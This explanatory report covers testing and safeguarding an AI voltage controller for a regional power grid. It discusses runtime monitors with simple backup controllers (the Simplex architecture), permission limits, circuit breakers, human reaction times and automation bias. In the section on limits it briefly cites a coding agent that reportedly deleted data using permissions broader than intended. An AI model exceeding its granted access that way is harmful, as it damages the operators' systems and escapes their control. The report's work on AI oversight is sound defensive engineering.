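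The choice of time step can also hide a failure. Grid2Op tasks advance five minutes at a time, so a collapse like the Iberian grid's, which came 27 seconds after the first large loss of generation, would fit between two decisions. Marchesini and colleagues acknowledge that their grids are much smaller than real ones, that the data are synthetic, and that the rule for disconnecting overloaded lines does not fully match what operators do. They also say that future versions should check whether the grid survives the loss of any single component, as real operators must, instead of relying on random line failures.

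Simulation is still useful, although the objection limits what a pass can prove. If a simulated failure looks plausible, engineers can check it with real equipment before anyone is at risk. They can also test the simulator by recreating past events, such as the sudden losses of load in Virginia. If the simulated data centres stay connected, unlike the real ones, the simulator's results for that kind of disturbance are not credible. A simulator that reproduces known failures may still miss unknown ones, so the company also needs fault injection and a staged release.

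### What should count as a pass?

Accuracy is a poor basis for passing the controller, because a small error that is harmless one day can start a cascade on another. The company should instead set limits on what happens to the grid. The limits below are invented for a region with about 4,000 MW of demand.

| Measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Size of the disturbance that spreads | After the loss of any one plant or line, nothing else disconnects. After the loss of any two, no more than 300 MW follows |
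| Time to contain it | The last disconnection comes within 5 seconds of the first |
| Time to recover | Voltage is normal everywhere within 2 minutes, and all customers have power within an hour |
| Communications lost | Within 2 seconds each plant changes to a fixed local rule, and the grid meets the other three marks for 8 hours |

The 300 MW limit should be based on how large a loss the neighbouring grids can absorb, because they would have to make it up. The five-second limit is based on the Iberian blackout, in which the second large loss came 19 seconds after the first and the third came about a second later. Thapa and colleagues propose measuring containment time from detection, but for a voltage cascade it should be measured from the first disconnection. Otherwise, a controller that needs 20 seconds to detect a problem and two to contain it would score well despite acting too late.

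Measuring recovery time also requires a fixed end point. Tjhay and colleagues measure from the lowest point after a disturbance to the highest point that follows. By this measure, the grid took about 24 to 28 hours on average to return towards its undisturbed state after random faults, and 88 hours when the second learned program chose the faults. But service may become acceptable long before the highest point, so the measure can overstate how long recovery takes for customers. Tjhay and colleagues leave the choice of pass marks to future work with grid operators.

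Engineers should test lost communications together with other faults, because the power cut that disconnects a plant may also disable the nearest telephone exchange. They should also test what happens when communications return. If all 20 plants switch back from the local rule at once, the change could disturb the voltage. A short random delay at each plant may be enough to prevent this.

The marks should apply separately to each type of disturbance, such as storms, equipment faults and sudden losses of load. With 3,000 successful trials of each of ten types, the company could claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 for every type. The combined 30,000 trials would support a claim of an overall rate below 1 in 10,000 only if the types occurred in the same proportions in service as in the trials. Otherwise, thousands of easy trials could hide poor performance in storms.

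The present controller should go through the same trials. If it passes and the learned controller fails, the company has a clear reason to keep the present one. If both fail in the same disturbances, the weakness is probably in the grid or the plants' protection, and switching controllers would not remove it.

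## Which designs keep a failure local, and can people intervene in time?

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that even after testing and verification before installation, a learned controller may meet disturbances that engineers did not anticipate. Engineers therefore also need safeguards that work while the controller is running. The regional grid company has to limit the damage its voltage controller could do and work out which of the controller's decisions staff can realistically check.

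### Limits on what the AI can change

Thapa and colleagues describe "bounded deployment", where an operator restricts an AI system's permissions and connections, requires human approval for some of its changes, and keeps a way to undo them. These limits stop a failure from spreading from the AI's output to the equipment. They might have prevented the deletion that newspaper sources attributed to Amazon's coding agent, since Amazon said the engineer's permissions were broader than expected.

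It also helps to limit how fast physical equipment can change its output. Suppose each of the company's 20 plants can supply or absorb up to 50 units of reactive power, and the controller sends a command every four seconds. Without a limit, one bad command could switch every plant from full supply to full absorption at once, a total change of 2,000 units. If each plant's own control unit allows a change of only 5 units per command, the same switch takes 80 seconds. In Spain, some generators without such limits changed their output so quickly that the effect on voltage was comparable to switching equipment on or off, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026).

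The limit slows good commands as much as bad ones. With it, the company's controller could have moved each plant by at most 35 units in the 27 seconds of the Iberian collapse. A limit that depends on local voltage would slow good commands less. A plant whose voltage is high could carry out a large command to absorb reactive power, but only a small command to supply it.

### A simple controller in reserve

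The Simplex architecture pairs a high-performing but unverified controller with a simpler one that engineers have proved safe. A monitor selects which one controls the system. Engineers originally proposed the architecture for trying out new controllers on safety-critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025).

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to a simulated microgrid, a small local grid with solar panels, a battery and a diesel generator. A neural network controlled the voltage from the solar panels. The backup was a droop controller, a standard type that changes voltage in proportion to an imbalance in reactive power. Voltage had to stay within 3 per cent of 0.48 kilovolts (kV), so the upper limit was 0.4944 kV.

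The monitor relies on a function *h* of the microgrid's voltages and currents that is negative in every unsafe state and zero or more in every other state. While the backup is in control, the rate of change of *h* is at least −*σ*(*h*), where *σ* is an increasing function that equals zero when *h* does. This limits how fast *h* can fall, and the limit tightens to zero as *h* approaches zero, so *h* cannot become negative. If *h* is positive, the backup can therefore still keep the microgrid safe.

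The system repeats these steps every 3.2 milliseconds (ms):

1. The neural network reads the currents and calculates a command.
2. The monitor predicts the value of *h* after one more period under that command, and subtracts the largest possible error in the prediction.
3. The command goes to the equipment if the result is above zero and the voltages and currents are too far from their operating limits to cross them within one period.
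4. Otherwise the droop controller takes over immediately.
5. The neural network regains control once *h* is large enough that, at its present rate of change, it could not reach zero for several periods. This prevents constant switching back and forth.

Suppose *h* is 0.10 and the network's command would lower it by 0.06 in one period, give or take 0.01. At worst, *h* would fall to 0.03, so the monitor allows the command. If *h* is then 0.04 and the network repeats the command, *h* could fall to −0.03, so the monitor switches to the backup while *h* is still positive. The monitor needs to check only one period ahead because the backup can handle whatever follows.

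To test the switch, Damare and colleagues replaced the neural network with a faulty controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the monitor switched at 0.4921 kV on average, about three periods (9 ms) before the voltage would have crossed the limit. Switching this late lets the network operate in most of the safe range. In ordinary runs, the monitor never switched, and the network brought the voltage to its target in 68 to 81 ms on average, depending on the equipment connected, compared with 102 to 116 ms for the droop controller.

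The safety proof applies to a mathematical model of the microgrid. The model's voltages were within 0.21 per cent of those from a detailed industry simulator, but engineers would struggle to model a whole region as closely because existing models predict the behaviour of data centres poorly. The proof also assumes correct measurements. Both controllers used the same two current readings, so a faulty sensor could give both of them wrong data.

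Nesti and colleagues built the same kind of safeguard for a pendulum and a small rover. They ran the neural network on a separate virtual computer so the monitor and backup would keep working if the network crashed or responded late. Cloudflare's new proxy had no such separation, and a bad file for its bot detector stopped it from handling any requests.

Nesti and colleagues warn that the design can make a system unstable by alternating between two controllers, and that communication between its two virtual computers adds delay. In the microgrid tests, a round trip to the computer running the neural network took 4.34 ms, so every command arrived one period late. A monitor at that distance would have lost almost half of its 9 ms margin, so it belongs next to the equipment it protects.

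A weak backup also restricts the AI, because the learned controller can operate only where the backup is certain to recover. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) widens that region for mobile robots by switching among several backups. Another option is a safety filter, which corrects a dangerous command instead of replacing the controller. But a filter must solve an optimisation problem while the system runs, and it can make commands jump rapidly back and forth.

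### Circuit breakers and load-shedding

A circuit breaker interrupts a flow before it does more damage. In software, it stops a program from sending requests to a service that keeps failing, which breaks the cycle of retries. On a stock exchange, it halts trading after a large fall in prices, so trading programs stop reacting to one another's sales and people have time to find out what is wrong. During the interruption, customers lose the service and investors cannot sell. Investors who expect a halt may also hurry to sell before it begins.

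The FAA's network stabilised once L3Harris blocked two sites, but staff first had to search the country for the source of the flood. An automatic limit on connection attempts from each site might have stabilised the network within seconds. It would have cut off a radio site and a radar site, a small loss compared with halting departures nationwide.

Load-shedding automatically cuts off some electricity customers so that the rest can keep their supply. It can stop a fall in frequency, but it could not correct the high voltage in Spain and Portugal. Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, said its defences activated as planned but could not isolate an incident of this kind. The expert panel has recommended that operators update these defences to deal with fast changes in voltage.

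### Independent zones and different backups

Dividing a system into zones can stop a failure at the boundary if each zone can survive alone. On 4 July 2025, an overloaded line in the Czech Republic disconnected, and the area around it then lost its two remaining connections to the grid. Demand there exceeded generation by so much that load-shedding could not stop the frequency from falling, and the area collapsed immediately, according to ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026). For example, if an isolated area has 1,000 MW of demand and load-shedding can remove at most half of it, the area needs at least 500 MW of its own generation to survive.

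When the lines to France disconnected during the Iberian blackout, the separation protected the rest of Europe, where only a small part of southern France was briefly disturbed. But the peninsula lost its neighbours' support, and Red Eléctrica described the interconnection as crucial to the peninsula's recovery.

Separate zones also need more spare capacity. If the largest plant in each of ten connected regions produces 300 MW, a shared reserve of 300 MW covers the loss of any one of them. Ten isolated regions would need 3,000 MW in total. Even then, zones offer little protection against a fault in something they all share, such as the feature file that Cloudflare sent to every machine in its network.

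For the same reason, a backup should differ from the system it replaces. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that different algorithms or sensors share fewer ways to fail than copies of the same software. Since AI models from different companies often make the same mistakes, the grid company's best backup is probably a fixed rule at each plant that uses only the voltage measured there. Such a rule would keep working if the telephone network failed or a distant substation sent a false reading. But it would perform worse on ordinary days, because the plants could not coordinate.

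Redundancy uses computing power and energy, so Xing and Lin suggest running fewer redundant systems and checks when the risk is low. That could save a lot of money, but an operator would need a reliable way to tell that the risk was low, because a system can be close to a threshold without obvious signs.

### Keeping manual operation in practice

People can also serve as a backup if they still know how to do the work. Suppose 20 operators each make 500 voltage adjustments a year. If the AI takes over 99 per cent of them, each operator makes only five. To stay in practice, each could work two eight-hour shifts a year with the AI switched off. If they took turns, the grid would be under manual control for 320 hours, nearly 4 per cent of the year, and voltage control would be slower during that time.

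Simulator training avoids this risk, and Sharma and Pursiainen call for substantial investment in it. But operators training on a simulator will not discover that a hand-operated switch has rusted or that nobody has the key to a substation. Air traffic controllers direct aircraft themselves every day, so they did not have to relearn that skill during the US ground stop.

### When safeguards spread the failure

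Until 2011, German solar installations disconnected automatically when the grid's frequency reached 50.2 hertz (Hz), slightly above the normal 50. High frequency means too much generation, so disconnecting was sensible for any one installation. But *Grid-related ancillary services*, a page from Germany's economics ministry (BMWi), reports that about 9 gigawatts (GW) could disconnect at once in sunny weather, three times what Europe's reserve could replace, so the excess would suddenly become a shortage. Plants with a total capacity of 27 GW, including wind farms, would also disconnect at 49.5 Hz, when the grid was already short of power.

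FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011), from a German technical body for electricity networks, identified about 315,000 solar units that needed new settings. Options included reducing output gradually as frequency rose and giving different types of equipment different cut-off frequencies. If 9 GW disconnects in 30 equal steps, each step removes 0.3 GW, and the disconnections stop when the frequency stops rising. Europe has required solar equipment to respond in stages since 2018, and this has already helped steady the grid's frequency, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Solar power poses no risk to German grid stability*.

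Data centres in Virginia still have a similar problem. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, a presentation for the grid operator PJM, says that about 3,800 MW switched to backup power that day. Henry, in *Large Load Risk*, gives roughly 3,000 MW, as did news reports. POWER Magazine explains that each owner prefers to switch early because using the batteries costs almost nothing and interrupting the computers is very expensive. Developers copied designs from site to site, so many sites switch together.

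In Ireland, sudden losses of data-centre load grew from 74 MW in January 2022 to 387 MW in May 2025. Utility Dive reports that grid operators there have proposed a rule that would still let data centres switch to backup during a voltage dip, but would generally require them to restore at least 90 per cent of their demand within half a second of the voltage recovering. A fast return suits a grid whose generators are still producing the power, but it would be harmful in a case like the AWS outage, where too many renewals at once kept the recovering system overloaded.

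An off switch for faulty AI can also make failures coincide. Suppose ten grid operators use the same learned controller, and its supplier can disable all ten copies at once. The supplier could stop a dangerous fault everywhere within seconds, but a false alarm or an intruder could also disable all ten. If each operator had its own switch, and each switch misfired once in ten years, one operator would lose its controller about once a year. A shared switch with the same error rate would misfire only once in ten years, but all ten operators would then need their fallbacks at the same moment.

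A fallback that works for one unit may fail when every unit needs it. Waymo's remote workers could help some cars at dark signals but not a whole fleet. A storm might switch all 20 of the grid company's plants to their local rules in the same second. If each then absorbed 10 units less reactive power, the total change would be 200 units, while a test at one plant would involve only 10. Thapa and colleagues warn that AI protection systems near one another could also react to each other and amplify a disturbance, though they acknowledge that evidence on how AI failures spread between systems is sparse.

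### How much time do people have?

A person can press a button within a second of an expected signal, but an unexpected one takes longer to understand. According to Thapa and colleagues, people have to detect a problem, check the alert, interpret it, pass it on, approve a response, carry it out and confirm that it worked. At ten seconds a step, this would take 70 seconds, more than twice as long as the Iberian collapse. Diagnosis alone often takes much longer. Amazon's engineers needed 50 minutes to trace their outage to DNS, and Cloudflare's needed more than two hours to be confident that the feature file had caused theirs.

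| Decision | Time available | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to the microgrid's backup | About 9 ms | Nothing |
| React to a price in automated trading | A fraction of a second | Nothing |
| Avoid a collision six seconds ahead | 6 seconds | Brake, if already watching the road |
| Stop the Iberian cascade after the first large loss | 27 seconds | Use a prepared switch, at best |
| Rebalance PJM's grid after losing data-centre load | 30 minutes allowed, 9 taken | Check and adjust the automatic response |
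| Repair a generator after a 30-day warning | Weeks | Investigate and get a second opinion |

Drivers who rely on automation may not be watching the road. At 60 mph, a car travels about 134 metres in five seconds, so a driver who needs that long to look up and understand the situation cannot avoid a stopped car 100 metres ahead. A handover to the driver can also come at a bad moment. In the eight-car test of adaptive cruise control, it came in the middle of a traffic wave.

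People have more time if they act before the first failure. At 12:32 on the day of the Iberian blackout, Spain had connected about 58 per cent of the capacity of its shunt reactors, coils that lower voltage by absorbing reactive power. ENTSO-E reports that staff had to disconnect reactors during the earlier oscillations, when voltage was low, and could not connect the remaining capacity in time because they switched it manually. Voltage had risen after they calmed the oscillations but had stayed within the permitted range, so there was no clear sign of an emergency.

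Sharma and Pursiainen match their four oversight modes to different kinds of work. The last column compares their proposals with the times above.

| Mode | Proposed use | Does it fit the time available? |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | Balancing load, stopping electrical cascades | Yes, but people can only set limits beforehand |
| Human on the loop (watches and can override) | Predictive maintenance, steady operation | Yes for maintenance. In steady operation, only if trouble develops over minutes |
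| Human in the loop (must approve) | Restoring service, reconfiguring the network | Usually, unless requests for approval pile up |
| Human in command (sets goals and limits) | Crises and disaster recovery | Yes for decisions over hours or days, but not in the first seconds |

Human-on-the-loop oversight is least suited to tightly coupled infrastructure, because steady operation can turn into a collapse within seconds, and an operator with full authority to override a controller may not have time to do so.

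Sharma and Pursiainen also argue that AI struggles with cascading failures that go beyond its training, which is in some tension with the proposal for full automation. They partly resolve this by requiring that other safeguards keep the system safe. A simple controller with proven limits can act within milliseconds, and people can keep authority over decisions that leave time to think.

### Do people catch the AI's mistakes?

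Even with enough time, people may accept bad advice because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. Control-room designers could reduce the effect of extra effort by making it as quick to reject a recommendation as to accept it.

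Training and motivation may help people reject wrong advice from an AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with members of the public on easy identification tasks where the AI's advice was wrong. Cadets' odds of following the advice were about 61 per cent lower, after adjusting for trust in AI, practice scores, sex and age. If a member of the public had a 20 per cent chance of following the advice, a comparable cadet would have about a 9 per cent chance. Cadets are an unusual group to begin with, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of training from those of selection.

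*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks like those in their own work, and the studies that did find bias in such experts found much weaker effects. This is encouraging for infrastructure, but experiments are usually short. An operator who has received good advice from a system for three years may check that advice less carefully than a volunteer who suspects some of it is wrong.

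There is less evidence from control rooms. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes a study of 92 people in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant, where one of four groups had AI support. Their average age was 25 and only some knew control room work, so the results are a limited guide to how experienced operators would perform. Research on time pressure, which is especially relevant to emergencies, is also inconclusive. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, suggests that the effect of time pressure on automation bias may depend on the task.

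*AutoGraph* (2025) compared software with people who carried out set procedures in a simulated nuclear control room, and the software was faster in every scenario. But the experiment measured how long it took to complete a known procedure, whereas in an unfamiliar emergency the hard part is often choosing the right procedure.

### Should AI only advise?

One way to contain AI's mistakes is to let it advise but never act. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first AI-based tools in a grid control room. It offers operators several plans for relieving overloaded lines, and they keep full control. Comparing plans may make them think more carefully than they would about a single recommendation. But advice can still cause trouble when many people follow it, as in the route-guidance example, and human approval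 takes too long during a fast cascade.

The Iberian blackout is strong evidence that some decisions need automation, but the automation need not be AI. ENTSO-E found that renewable plants in Spain kept a fixed ratio between real and reactive power and did not respond to voltage changes. Ordinary voltage controls at those plants and automatic switches for the shunt reactors would have responded within seconds. The panel said the solutions were already technically feasible.

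The best argument for giving AI direct control is that fixed rules based on local conditions can also make a cascade worse, as they did in Spain. A learned controller with readings from the whole region might respond better. The evidence so far is modest. In a simulated microgrid, the neural network that Damare and colleagues tested settled the voltage about 35 ms sooner than the droop controller. On larger simulated grids, learned controllers have not clearly outperformed well-designed rules.

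The regional company could combine the two approaches. Every 15 minutes, the AI would calculate new settings for the fixed rule at each plant, and an operator would approve any unusual ones. The rules would respond to voltage within a fraction of a second. Each plant should accept only settings within a range that engineers have proved safe, because one bad calculation could reach all 20. Settings should also expire if the AI or the telephone network fails, but at slightly different times so that the plants do not all change at once. If trials reveal disturbances that the fixed rules cannot stop but the learned controller can, the company would have a good reason to let the controller act directly within the same limits.
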